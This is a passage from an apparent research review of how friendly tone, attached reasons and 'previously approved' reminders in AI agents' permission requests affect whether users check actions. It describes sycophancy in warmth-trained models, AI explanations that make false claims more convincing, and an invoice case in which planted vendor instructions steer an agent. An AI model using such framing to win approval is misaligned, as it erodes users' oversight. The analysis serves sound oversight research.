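In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan and colleagues cite an experiment with financial advisers as evidence that people trust a friendlier adviser more, even when its guidance is worse. The evidence is weaker than it sounds. For that experiment, reported in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) analysed data from 31 people who each used two chatbots, one with an "extroverted" persona and one with a "conscientious" persona. Despite the word "agents" in the title, the chatbots gave advice but took no actions.

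Participants played investors with particular preferences, discussed four shares with each adviser, and ranked the shares by how much they wanted to invest in each. The researchers compared these rankings with an expert's, using a correlation that is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation averaged 0.12 with the extroverted adviser and 0.26 with the conscientious one. Takayanagi and colleagues report no significance test for this difference, and with so few people and shares it could easily be due to chance.

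Participants rated their willingness to use the extroverted adviser at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.89 for the conscientious one (p = 0.005). The group as a whole did not report significantly more trust in the extroverted adviser. Only participants whose preferences both advisers had recorded reasonably well reported significantly higher emotional trust in it, meaning they felt more content relying on it.

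The experiment also changed more than tone, because the instructions for the extroverted persona called for low conscientiousness. The resulting adviser focused on the positive side of investments and overlooked serious drawbacks. If participants did make worse choices with it, this omission may have been the cause rather than its cheerful manner.

Work by Ibrahim and colleagues suggests how a friendly style and worse content can occur together. They studied how warmth affects models, not how it affects users' decisions. They told GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style without changing the meaning or the facts, and trained five models on the results. They then asked the original and warm models factual and medical questions.

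Training for warmth raised the share of wrong answers by 7.4 percentage points on average, although the abstract gives a higher range of 10 to 30 points. The increase was 11 points when users stated a false belief with their question, such as "I think the answer is London" after asking for the capital of France. Warm models were therefore more likely to go along with a user's mistake, which researchers call sycophancy. Training on human feedback can also encourage sycophancy.

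To test whether any retraining would have had this effect, the researchers trained three of the models on the same replies rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and unemotional). These models did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as before, and all but one kept their scores on tests of general knowledge and mathematics. A developer who relied on such tests could therefore miss the problem.

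Telling a model to be warm, without retraining it, had smaller and less consistent effects. All five models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. The researchers have also made their claim more cautious. Their first version was titled *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), but the published title replaces "makes them less reliable" with "can reduce accuracy".

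If the same happens in agents, a warm agent could be more likely to agree with a user who wrongly believes that a folder is safe to delete, and then to repeat the mistake in its approval request. This is an extrapolation, because Ibrahim and colleagues tested answers to questions, not actions. The effect would also depend on where the friendly words come from. A persona trained into the model might make the request less accurate, but if ordinary software adds "Nearly done!" after the model has written the request, the phrase can't affect the accuracy of the rest.

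The effects of warmth on the user and on the model can compound. Suppose 10% of an agent's requests contain a false statement and users approve half of those, so 5% of all requests are both false and approved. That figure rises to 6% if warmth either makes users approve 60% of the false requests or raises the agent's share of false requests to 12%. If both happen, it reaches 7.2%. A company that compared only the final figures for a warm and a neutral agent couldn't tell whether to change the wording or the model. The quiz avoided this problem by holding the content fixed.

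### Politeness in consent dialogs

Persuasive design means building an interface to steer people towards a particular choice. It can help users, as when a default setting protects their privacy. Manipulative patterns, often called dark patterns, steer people towards a choice that benefits the company but harms them. Some websites hide the button for refusing, and others label it so that refusing sounds foolish. Friendly wording in an approval request could have a similar effect even if the developer only wanted the agent to be pleasant.

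In *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) showed 80,000 users of an online privacy tool variations of a consent dialog with different requests and buttons. Users were less likely to consent when the request was polite, and also when the button labels suggested that the decision was voluntary. Both results surprised Böhme and Köpsell, because research in social psychology had suggested the opposite.

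Böhme and Köpsell explain this result as two opposing effects of politeness. Politeness seemed to encourage consent slightly, as the earlier research would predict. But many users were used to having to accept software licence agreements to continue, and they clicked "accept" more readily the more a dialog looked like one. Polite wording and voluntary-sounding buttons weakened the resemblance, which reduced consent by more than politeness increased it. To distinguish automatic responses from considered ones, Böhme and Köpsell looked at how long users took and whether they opened the online help.

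This explanation could lead to the opposite prediction for agents. The familiar dialog in 2010 was formal, so a polite request stood out. If an agent makes every request in a friendly tone, users come to accept friendly requests out of habit, and a plain one may get more attention. The effect of a phrase would then depend less on its warmth than on how closely it resembles requests the user has already approved many times.

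The consent rate also can't show whether politeness helped people decide well, because sharing data with a privacy tool is neither right nor wrong, unlike sending confidential invoices to an auditor, which is wrong.

In cookie notices, the label on the reject option may matter more than the message above it. *Cookie disclaimers* (2024) found that this label had a significant effect on users' decisions, while text that favoured one choice did not. An agent's button labels are therefore worth testing along with its message. For example, "Go ahead!" and "Not now" are friendly labels, but they give the user no clear way to forbid the action permanently.

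### Testing tone in approval requests

The chatbot and consent-dialog experiments leave even the direction of the effect uncertain. The quiz gives some reason to expect that friendly wording would increase approvals of both risky and harmless actions. It doesn't support an estimate of how much the unsafe approval rate would rise, because a participant could reject the chatbot's answer and move on, whereas a user who denies an agent's request may leave their own work unfinished. The prospect of unfinished work could lead users to approve requests with or without a friendly tone.

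Repetition is another difference. Quiz participants saw only six warm answers, too few to show whether the effect would fade as people got used to the tone. People who supervise coding agents may also check the work so little already that tone could hardly reduce their scrutiny further. Tone might have a larger effect on less frequent decisions, such as whether to make a payment, though users may not examine those closely either.

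The friendly phrases in an approval request also differ from those in the chatbot experiments. "Amazing question!" praises the user, whereas "Nearly done!" reports progress and may make the user reluctant to delay the task. In "I'd just like to send report.csv", the word "just" adds warmth but also makes the action sound minor. "Shall I go ahead?" turns a permission check into a polite question. An experiment that combined all three phrases could show that the friendly version raises approvals, but not which phrase a developer should remove.

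A better experiment would hold the facts constant, vary these phrases separately, and include both a blunt request and a neutral one. Comparing early requests with later ones would show whether any effect of tone lasts.

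## Reasons attached to a request

A rationale note seems to give the user grounds for saying yes, which a cheerful phrase does not. When the agent in the invoice example asks to send report.csv "so they have everything they need for the review", the action seems to have a purpose, and the user may not check further. Researchers have studied whether reasons have this effect, and whether the reasons have to be good, in favours between strangers, phone permission requests and advice from AI systems. None of the experiments described here tested an agent's approval requests.

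### The copier experiment

A placebic reason has the form of a reason but adds no information to the request. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) tested such reasons at a copying machine in a university library. When someone was about to pay for copies, an experimenter said they had 5 or 20 pages and asked to use the machine first. Of the 120 people asked, some heard no reason, some heard "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone who uses a copier, and the rest heard "because I'm in a rush". The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages than the other person, and as large if the experimenter had more.

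| Favour | Agreed with no reason | Agreed with placebic reason | Agreed with real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% (9 of 15) | 93% (14 of 15) | 94% (15 of 16) |
| Large | 24% (6 of 25) | 24% (6 of 25) | 42% (10 of 24) |

For a small favour, the placebic reason worked as well as the real one, but for a large favour it worked no better than no reason. Langer and colleagues suggested that people follow a script of agreeing to a favour if any reason is given, and consider what the reason says only when the favour would take some effort.

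Popular accounts usually leave out the results for large favours. Gelman (2024), in *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, found a business book and a news story that present the word "because" as persuasive in itself. Across small and large favours combined, 37.5% of people agreed when given no reason, 50% when given a placebic (empty) reason and 62.5% when given a real one, so the placebic reason raised agreement only half as much as the real one.

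The data are also thin. The placebic reason's effect was that 14 people agreed instead of nine. Gelman puts that difference at 33 percentage points with a standard error of 14. Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups, gives p = 0.08. Langer and colleagues reported a significant result for small favours, but their test combined the people who heard the placebic reason with those who heard the real one. The contrast between small and large favours is even less certain, at 33 points with a standard error of 19. An experimenter who knew the hypothesis also ran half of the sessions.

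Later studies have not settled the matter. Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, repeated the copier set-up with different reasons. Fewer people agreed when the experimenter said "because I don't want to wait" than when the experimenter claimed to feel really sick. Two further studies, with 42 and 96 people, did not reproduce the original result. Folkes concluded that people do take in the content of a reason. These studies were small too, and they changed some of the original wording. Langer and colleagues replied that the new results gave them no reason to change their position that people are "sometimes mindful and sometimes not".

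The consultancy Irrational Labs describes a less directly relevant test by Heino and colleagues (2018), who sent teenagers daily text messages reminding them to wear an activity monitor. Adding a reason such as "Because your participation is precious" made no reliable difference. But teenagers who had not agreed to receive reminders wore the monitor for about as long, so the messages may have had too little effect for their wording to matter.

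An empty reason may still do harm when an agent proposes something risky, even though people at the copier seemed to listen when the favour was large. A large favour there meant a longer wait, and the experimenter announced the number of pages. Approving an agent's action takes one click whether the action renames a file or deletes a year of records. If people listen because agreeing takes effort, they will treat a risky action like a small favour. If they listen because a request seems serious, a prompt such as "python3 setup.py" still doesn't show them that it is.

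In another experiment, Langer and colleagues posted a pointless five-question survey to 40 doctors and 40 people from the telephone directory. Among the doctors, 55% returned it when the covering letter took what the researchers considered a usual form (a signed request or an unsigned demand), and 32% returned it when the form was unusual. The people from the directory did not show this pattern, with 20% returning it for the usual form and 37% for the unusual one. Langer and colleagues suggested that they were used to different kinds of letter. With about 20 people in each group this is weak evidence, but it fits Böhme and Köpsell's finding that people accept a dialog more readily the more it looks like ones they have accepted before. Someone who has approved dozens of requests ending in "so that the build can finish" may respond to the familiar form of the sentence and not notice when the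 rest of it changes.

### Reasons in phone permission requests

Phone permissions are a closer parallel to approval requests, because a person decides whether software may do something, and the reason comes from the software's side. On an iPhone, an app's developer can add a line of explanation, called a purpose string, to the system's request. In a talk for developers, Apple goes through purpose strings that would fail its app review and shows how to make them clear and specific.

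Tan, Nguyen and colleagues (2014), in *The effect of developer-specified explanations for permission requests on smartphone user behavior*, showed people screenshots of iPhone permission requests with and without a purpose string, the developer's explanation for the request. According to Xu's lecture slides on the study, in *Ubiquitous and Mobile Computing CS 528*, 568 participants approved 74% of requests that had one and 66% of requests that didn't, a statistically significant difference. The researchers also wrote 14 purpose strings for a fictional app called Party Planner. Participants rated some of these strings more highly than others, but approval rates didn't differ significantly between them.

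As in the copier result, any reason seems to have worked as well as a good one. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that giving a reason helps. This study had 772 participants, so if each saw one of the 14 strings, about 55 people saw each string. In that case, approval rates for two strings could have differed by 15 percentage points without the difference being statistically significant.

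A larger, newer experiment found no effect from giving reasons. In *Approximate vs Precise*, Berke and Johnson (2026) showed 2,579 American Android users pictures of location requests from a wallpaper app, a local news app and a ride-share app, and asked them to choose as if they were using their own phones. A control group saw no reasons. The others saw a reason meant to be informative, an empty one ("Your location is needed for app functionality"), or one that also mentioned advertising.

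Participants' choices depended on the app. They denied location access to the wallpaper app, which doesn't need it, 42.9% of the time, compared with 16.9% for the news app and 2.4% for the ride-share app. None of the reasons made a detectable difference, even the one that mentioned advertising. Only 32% of participants could correctly identify the reason the last app had given, so most had either not read it or not remembered it. Among those who could, the reasons still had no significant effect. However, that analysis covered only the ride-share app, which almost everyone allowed, so it was unlikely to detect an effect.

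The wallpaper app offered the best chance of finding an effect, because people were most divided about it. But the reason meant to be informative for that app was that location would help "improve our service", which is hardly more informative than the empty reason. The experiment is therefore good evidence that adding just any reason doesn't reliably raise approval, but weaker evidence that people ignore a reason with real content.

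Tan and colleagues may have found an effect because their participants saw requests both with and without reasons, which could have made a missing reason stand out. Berke and Johnson, who found no effect, used a control group that never saw a reason and so had nothing to compare the requests with. If this explains the difference, users might be warier of an occasional request without a reason when the agent usually gives one, but an agent that never gives reasons would not make users warier by leaving them out.

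Elbitar, Hart and Bugiel (2025), in *The Power of Words*, found that wording matters. They first collected reasons for permission requests from popular Android apps. Of 720 sentences, 58% named a specific feature, such as searching for petrol stations. Another 12% stated only that the app needed the permission to work, and 30% mentioned no function at all. A few included a guarantee, such as "we do not track your location".

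They then tested different wordings on 960 people. In one version, the app asked for the camera so that it could "work correctly". In another, it asked politely, explained that it could not scan documents otherwise, and added: "We do not collect or transfer any personal data outside your phone." People were more likely to allow access with the longer version, and felt better informed, more satisfied and more in control. CISPA, the research centre where the three work, says the study shows that developers can expect more approvals when they give specific reasons.

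A specific reason can help someone decide. But in this comparison, the version that left people feeling better informed also added the word "please" and a guarantee that the user cannot verify from the request. The guarantee is reassurance in the strict sense, so people's feeling of being better informed doesn't prove that they were.

### When an explanation makes a mistake more convincing

Experiments on AI advice, unlike permission studies such as the consent-dialog experiment, can show whether people approve things they should refuse, because the researchers know which advice is wrong.

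Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) applied the copier idea to software in *The impact of placebic explanations on trust in intelligent systems*. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI*, cite that paper and the copier experiment as evidence that even poor explanations can change what people believe and do. They also cite Folkes for this claim, although Folkes did not reproduce the copier result. A person may trust a system and still check its work, so experiments that record what people accepted are more useful than those that measure only trust.

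Bansal and colleagues (2021) tested explanations in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, using tasks on which people and the AI performed about equally well. Following the AI blindly brings no advantage on such tasks, so explanations can improve people's results only by helping them tell good advice from bad. Instead, as Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) recount in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, the explanations made people more likely to follow the AI both when it was right and when it was wrong, even when humans had written them. On the questions the AI got wrong, people did worse with its help than they would have alone.

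Researchers have proposed several causes. The mere presence of an explanation may raise trust, or it may anchor people to the AI's answer before they have thought of their own. Vasconcelos and colleagues add that reading the explanation often took about as much effort as doing the task. In a reading comprehension task, for example, people had to read the passage anyway to check a written argument for an answer.

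Language models can now write such arguments in any tone, and a pushy explanation may do more damage than a plain one. For *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues had 320 people judge from a short profile whether a student would pass a course, or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time. A quarter of participants saw only the prediction. The others also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation, with the words appearing gradually to discourage skimming. Participants made 20 judgements each and learned after each one whether they had been right.

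The explanations had no detectable effect on accuracy (p = 0.44), but they did affect how often people followed the AI. The effect was clearest for the neutral explanation, which led to significantly more reliance than the prediction alone (p = 0.03). The persuasive style came close to significance, while reliance seemed to drop with the extreme style, perhaps because people found it unconvincing. An agent's developer therefore can't assume that a rationale note is harmless just because it avoids persuasive language.

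Marusich and colleagues then analyzed right and wrong predictions separately. Without an explanation, people followed right predictions more often than wrong ones. With an explanation, they followed both more often, and the increase was at least as large for the wrong ones. In signal detection terms, people needed more suspicion before they disagreed, and they may also have become worse at telling good predictions from bad. The analysis was exploratory, so the results need to be tested in a new experiment.

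These explanations supported whatever the model had predicted, but they weren't intended to mislead. Danry and colleagues tested deliberately misleading explanations. They had 1,192 people rate 20 statements, either news headlines or trivia, from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI system judged the statement true or false, and participants could revise their answer. About half of these verdicts were wrong. Some participants saw only the verdicts, while others also saw an explanation generated by GPT-3, an early language model.

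A wrong verdict without an explanation raised belief in false headlines by an estimated 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points, more than 40% in each case, though most of the total effect still came from the verdict. People who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly better protected. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline believed it slightly more when it came with a deceptive explanation.

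The evidence is weaker for the claim in the title, that deceptive explanations convince people more than honest ones. It rests on how far people moved their ratings, in a comparison the researchers had not planned in advance. Someone who already suspects that a headline is false can't move their rating far when an honest explanation agrees, but can move it a lot when a deceptive one disagrees. The preprint also mislabels at least one trivia item. It lists "The black box in a plane is black" as true, and an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, although flight recorders are orange. The estimates above come from the headlines, so this error doesn't affect them directly.

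Deceptive explanations for false headlines were 0.35 points less effective when they did not logically support the verdict, a result that bears closely on rationale notes. For example, one false headline said that Planned Parenthood, an American health organisation, had announced an event called "Abort-a-Palooza", and the explanation described a nationwide bus tour. Even if the tour was real, it would not make the headline true. Some participants evidently noticed such gaps, so people don't respond to the form of a reason alone. The effect was smaller and not significant for true headlines (p = 0.13). The explanations also came without evidence, so participants who noticed a gap had only their own knowledge to go on.

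### When explanations help people catch mistakes

Vasconcelos and colleagues thought that people who accepted AI advice without reading the explanation might be making a sensible choice. If checking the explanation is as much work as doing the task, some people will trust the answer instead. An explanation that makes checking much easier should then reduce overreliance.

To test this, they asked people to pick the true exit of a maze from four possibilities, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. For some participants, a coloured line showed the route to the suggested exit. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the line passed through a wall, so anyone who traced it could catch the mistake without solving the maze.

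In the first study, with 340 people, the line made no detectable difference in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares. In mazes of 50 by 50 squares, people who saw the line accepted fewer wrong suggestions. The reduction was 1.74 (95% interval 0.89 to 2.76) on the scale of the researchers' statistical model, which is not a percentage. The smaller mazes were easy enough to solve without help, so the line saved little work there, but it saved a great deal in the largest ones.

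A second study replaced the line with written directions, such as "left, up, right, up". The directions describe the same route, so they contain the same evidence of a mistake, but the reader has to follow them square by square. People accepted more wrong suggestions with the directions than with the line, in both the medium and the large mazes. The directions were no better than no explanation. This is probably the most useful comparison for anyone designing an approval request, because the content stayed the same and only the effort of using it changed.

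The researchers then made wrong suggestions as obvious as they could by turning the line blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted one. Only 15 people saw this version, so the true rate could well be above zero, but the result suggests that overreliance is not inevitable. In another study, 114 people earned either one cent or 50 cents for each correct answer, and they accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the pay was higher.

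Participants in these studies had practised with the AI and had seen it make mistakes, an experience many users of agents will rarely have had. The explanations were also unusually honest because they always showed the route behind the suggestion, even when that route was impossible. Participants could check the route against the maze in front of them. The headline explanations in Danry and colleagues' experiment gave people nothing to check them against, and neither does a reason such as "so they have everything they need for the review".

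An explanation can also argue against the system's own advice. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), doctors diagnosed patients from written descriptions before and after seeing a suggestion from a simulated AI. When their trust in the AI was high, they switched to 26% of the wrong diagnoses it suggested, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. When trust was high, showing them reasons why the AI might be wrong reduced overreliance. Reasons in favour of its advice helped when trust was low and doctors were rejecting 68% of correct diagnoses. Each group had only about 20 doctors, and the system relied on them reporting their trust after every case, which users of agents would not do. Rationale notes for approval requests normally argue only for approval, but this experiment found that reasons on either side can help, depending on which error the person is more likely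 to make.

### The cost of checking

These results fit a simple model. Suppose an agent asks to do something that might cause a loss. The user can approve at once or check first, and will deny the request if the check reveals a problem. Checking is worthwhile when:

p × L × q > c

Here p is the user's estimate of the chance that the action is harmful, and L is the loss if it is. The chance that a check would reveal the harm is q, and c is the burden of the check, including the user's time and effort. The left side is the loss the user can expect to avoid by checking.

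In a hypothetical example, a user thinks there is a 2% chance that an agent's payment is wrong, which would cost $500. Opening the invoice would reveal a mistake, if there is one, 80% of the time and takes $3 worth of attention. The expected benefit is 0.02 × $500 × 0.8 = $8, so the user checks. Then the agent adds that this is a routine payment to a regular supplier, and the user's estimate of the risk falls to 0.5%. The expected benefit is now $2, less than the $3 worth of attention, so the user stops checking. If the agent also shows the invoice beside the payment details, so that comparing them takes only $1 worth of attention, checking is worthwhile again.

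| Request | Perceived risk (p) | Cost of checking (c) | Benefit of checking | Does the user check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reason | 2% | $3 | $8 | Yes |
| Reassuring reason | 0.5% | $3 | $2 | No |
| Reassuring reason, with invoice shown | 0.5% | $1 | $2 | Yes |

Whether the reassuring sentence harms the user depends on the real risk. If the risk is still 2%, approving without a check costs the user an average of $10 per request (2% of $500). Checking would cost $3 and let through a fifth of the mistakes, which adds $2 on average, so the sentence makes the user $5 worse off each time. But if payments to this supplier really go wrong only 0.5% of the time, an unchecked approval costs $2.50 on average and a checked one $3.50, so the sentence saves the user $1 each time.

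So a reason that lowers vigilance isn't necessarily bad, because people can't check everything and a good reason helps them see what they can safely leave unchecked. But the same sentence can accompany a payment of either kind, and the user can only tell which kind it is by checking. Reducing the cost of the check helps in both cases. With the invoice on screen and a real risk of 2%, the average cost falls to $3, below the $5 the user started with. At a risk of 0.5%, it falls to $1.50.

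An easy check is worth little if it rarely reveals a mistake. Suppose the agent shows its own one-line summary of the invoice, and reading it would expose a mistake only 10% of the time. At a perceived risk of 0.5%, the benefit is 25 cents, so reading the summary isn't worthwhile even if it costs only $1. A user who reads it may still feel they have checked the invoice, much as the programmers in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues felt after running tests that could not have exposed the defect.

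The maze experiments varied how much effort checking took and the reward for being right, and people responded as the model predicts. Doctors accepted more wrong diagnoses when they trusted the AI, which also fits the model if high trust amounts to a low estimate of the risk, although other things may have changed along with their trust. Persuasive explanations without evidence would mainly lower p, the estimate of the risk.

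The model may also explain why people might check so few commands from a coding agent. Most commands are harmless, so p is low, and working out what an unfamiliar script does can take a lot of effort. If the chance of harm is one in 10,000 and the loss is $500, a perfect check is worth five cents. Not checking is reasonable at those odds unless the loss is far larger, as it may be for a command that can wipe a company's database. A reassuring sentence could then do harm by making the loss seem smaller, without changing how likely the user thinks it is.

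Vasconcelos and colleagues suppose that people subconsciously weigh the effort of checking against its benefits before clicking "allow", whereas the script that Langer and colleagues proposed involves no weighing. If people weigh the effort, a designer can restore vigilance by making checks easier. If they are following a script, they won't notice that a check has become easier, and the designer has to break the script first, perhaps by changing how the request looks. The copier data fit both accounts, because a person who sees little at stake in a small favour also has little reason to weigh up an excuse. Berke and Johnson found that most people couldn't identify a reason they had just seen, which supports the script account, or at least suggests that people don't read the reasons. Both accounts may be true of the same user at different times of day.

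### What makes a reason informative

A useful test for a rationale note is whether the agent could attach it equally well to a harmful version of the same action. "So they have everything they need for the review" fits both a file of summary totals and a file of raw invoice rows. "The file has one total per supplier" would be false if the file contained raw rows, so it is at least relevant to the user's decision.

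A specific claim can still be wrong, and it is often more convincing than a vague one, so the user also needs something to compare it with. In the maze study, people could compare the line with the walls. For the claim about totals, software that the agent doesn't control could show the first few rows of the file next to the sentence. The comparison also has to be quick, or people may skip it, as many seem to have done with the written maze directions.

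The reason must also support the action, not just be true. An auditor may well need complete records for a review, but that doesn't justify sending them when the user had decided to send only totals. Danry and colleagues' results suggest that people sometimes notice when a reason doesn't support the action. They would probably notice more often if the request showed the reason beside the original instruction, because they wouldn't have to remember what they had asked for. Stating what the action will do can serve the same purpose, as can an interface that shows the agent's steps.

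An informative rationale note will sometimes give the user grounds to refuse the request. In the invoice example, an accurate reason would be "A note from the vendor asks for full invoice rows". That could alert the user to the planted instructions, because a vendor has no authority over what the user sends to an auditor. A developer who judged rationale notes by how often users approved the request would discard this one.

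## Reminders that an action was approved before

A reminder of an earlier approval also gives the user a reason to say yes, but the reason is a past decision, often the user's own. "You approved an email to the same address this morning" sounds more solid than a vague statement of purpose because it refers to something that happened.

The evidence on reminders of past approval comes from studies of how people grant permissions to agents and phone apps, experiments on double-checking, and one test in which an AI model received the reminder instead of a person. No experiment described here showed people the same agent requests with and without the reminder.

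### Four meanings of "previously approved"

The phrase can stand for claims that differ a good deal in what they leave open.

| Claim | In the invoice example | What the user still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| The same action with the same details | You approved sending this exact file to the auditor yesterday | Whether you checked it then, and whether it makes sense to do it again |
| A similar action | You approved an email to the auditor this morning | Whether the attachment is acceptable |
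| A standing rule that covers it | Your settings allow email to the auditor | Whether you had attachments like this in mind |
| Approval by someone else | A colleague in finance approved this | What the colleague saw and how closely they looked |

If a user has approved exactly the same action before and nothing seems to have gone wrong since, reviewing it again looks like wasted effort. It often is, but some actions are harmful because they are repeats, such as paying an invoice a second time.

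When a new action resembles one they already approved, people may also want to be consistent with their past choice. Refusing the second email could feel arbitrary, or like admitting that approving the first was a mistake. The reminder draws attention to the address, which the two emails share, and away from the attachment, where they differ.

If a standing rule covers an action, software normally runs it without asking. A request that cites a rule may therefore mean that the action falls partly outside it, so the user has reason to be more careful. But citing the rule can make approval seem like a formality.

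A colleague's approval could lower a user's scrutiny by suggesting that sensible people accept this kind of action. It could also make responsibility feel shared. A user who believes a colleague has checked the file may feel less need to open it, even though the colleague may have approved it assuming the user would check it.

### What an earlier approval is worth as evidence

Suppose a certain share of an agent's requests are dangerous, and a reviewer approves one of them. The approval is evidence of safety only to the extent that the reviewer approves safe requests more often than dangerous ones. Bayes' rule gives the chance that an approved request is dangerous:

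P(dangerous, given approval) = p × D / [p × D + (1 − p) × S]

Here p is the chance of danger before the review, D is the share of dangerous requests that the reviewer approves, and S is the share of safe ones. The testers in Anthropic's experiment caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, so D is 86.4%. If S is 97% and p is 1%, approval lowers the chance of danger only slightly, to 0.00864 ÷ (0.00864 + 0.9603), or about 0.9%. A reviewer who caught 90% of dangerous requests and approved the same share of safe ones would lower it to about 0.1%.

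The 97% approval rate for safe requests is an assumption. Anthropic gives no separate figure for safe requests, so 97% is the share of all requests for individual actions that Claude Code users approve. The error is small if dangerous requests are rare. If 1% of requests are dangerous, users must approve between 97% and 98% of the safe ones to reach 97% overall. A larger weakness is that the 97% comes from real users and the 86.4% from paid testers.

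The same calculation works for the reviewers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, who judged more carefully than the testers and saw different amounts of evidence.

| Who gave the earlier approval | Dangerous requests approved | Safe requests approved | Chance of danger, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid testers after 50 or more requests | 95% | 97% (assumed) | 0.98% |
| Paid testers, whole study | 86.4% | 97% (assumed) | 0.89% |
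| Reviewers with a conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 0.60% |
| Reviewers with the consequence-based interface | 24.2% | 85.8% | 0.28% |
| Hypothetical reviewer who catches 90% | 10% | 97% (assumed) | 0.10% |

How much an earlier approval should count depends on what the person saw when they gave it, but the reminder "you approved this before" doesn't include that information. Users may not be able to recall it themselves, since people are poor judges of whether they checked something well enough.

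The reminder could mislead a user into skipping a worthwhile check. In the earlier example, checking a $500 payment costs $3 and has an 80% chance of revealing any mistake. If the risk of a mistake is 1%, the expected benefit of checking is $4. An approval by someone like the average tester lowers that to $3.57, which is still more than the check costs. But if the user treats the approval as the work of a careful reviewer, the benefit seems to be only 42 cents, and the user stops checking.

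Repeated approvals are better evidence that an action is safe than a single approval, but weaker evidence than their number suggests. Ten independent reviews by people like the testers would reduce a 1% risk to about 0.3%. Ten approvals by one user are not independent, because a user who doesn't know what a command does the first time probably won't know the next time either.

The outcome of an approved action may be better evidence than the approval itself. If the action ran, and any harm would have come to light 80% of the time, an uneventful result lowers the risk from 1% to 0.2%, even if nobody read the request. This reasoning suits a command that might break a program, but not sending confidential data to a stranger, which can go unnoticed for months. All these figures also assume that the new request is identical to the old one, so they don't apply if the attachment has changed, because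 the earlier approval was for a different file.

### Habit or preference

Software practitioners describe approving requests with little judgement. Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 people who use AI agents at work and then surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful with requests over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, then noticed that the agent was "asking for similar permissions. So after that, I stopped caring". Another often approved requests without much thought when rushing to deliver something.

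Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may not reflect a preference. They base this warning on accounts like these, which point to habit and time pressure as well as fatigue. The warning applies to reminders too. If a user approved ten requests while too tired to read them, a reminder of those approvals would give the user a reason not to read the eleventh.

However, some of the decline in care may be reasonable. In the same survey, 31.8% said they oversee an agent less closely once it has proved reliable. They were reporting their own behaviour from memory, though, and some may have described inattention as trust.

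Code review records show a similar pattern without relying on memory. According to *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), people who reviewed code written by AI agents approved more of it over time and left 28% fewer comments on individual lines. The two changes had a correlation of −0.556. The paper favours habit over earned trust or workload as the explanation, arguing that reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agent would approve more code but inspect it just as closely.

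That argument is weaker than it looks, because a reviewer who has good reason to think mistakes are rare also has good reason to look for them less, and better code leaves less to comment on. The paper acknowledges that it can't rule out earned trust. This matters for reminders because a hundred past approvals are a track record only if the reviewer was reading rather than clicking by reflex, and the count doesn't show which.

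### Approvals that users store

Users can turn an approval into a standing rule, often with one click. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active Claude Code command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands, the text commands that control a computer. That share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. At some point, 62% of users had either switched off approval requests or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

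Many of these rules are very broad. Anthropic says that 5% of users allow any shell command and another 43% allow anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. The wording leaves unclear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with rules. An agent could truthfully say "your settings allow Python scripts" about a script that the user would never knowingly have approved. Auto mode ignores rules this broad, but they apply again when the user switches to another mode.

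Agents can reuse a user's earlier answer to a permission request in several ways. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tested five commercial agents. Two of the proposed systems, IsolateGPT and GAAP, treat each answer as a rule and apply it to later requests. Another uses a limited set of past decisions to predict what the user would decide. By contrast, when they tested ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode in May and June 2026, it asked for approval of every action that its permissions covered, and they found no way to approve actions in advance.

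Phones have a longer history of letting one answer cover many later actions. *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017) describes the permission system that Android adopted in version 6.0. The phone prompts the user the first time an app requests a sensitive permission, then applies the answer to that app's later requests for the same permission. A user who lets a map app use their location during a drive has therefore also let it use their location in the middle of the night.

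People often don't want their first approval to cover later actions. For *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), 36 people spent a week using phones that recorded each time an app used a protected resource. At the time, Android asked for permissions only at installation. When shown what their apps had done, participants said they would have liked to block about a third of the requests. Their answers depended on how private the data seemed and whether they understood why the app needed it. Installing an app was a cruder form of consent than approving a single agent action, because refusing a permission meant giving up the app. But a reminder that the user approved a "similar action" can also hide a difference between what they agreed to and what the agent is about to do.

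### An experiment with standing rules

In August 2026, Ting Yan tested whether people who write their own rules guard their limits more closely, in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. It organized their inbox and calendar, got them to the airport and finalized their travel plans.

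Eleven of the actions were part of the job. The other seven went beyond it: calling the airport, adding $12 of travel insurance, buying a $25 lounge pass, permanently deleting an old timesheet, reading bank transactions, reading private messages, and posting publicly that the user was travelling. None was an attack, and some might have seemed helpful.

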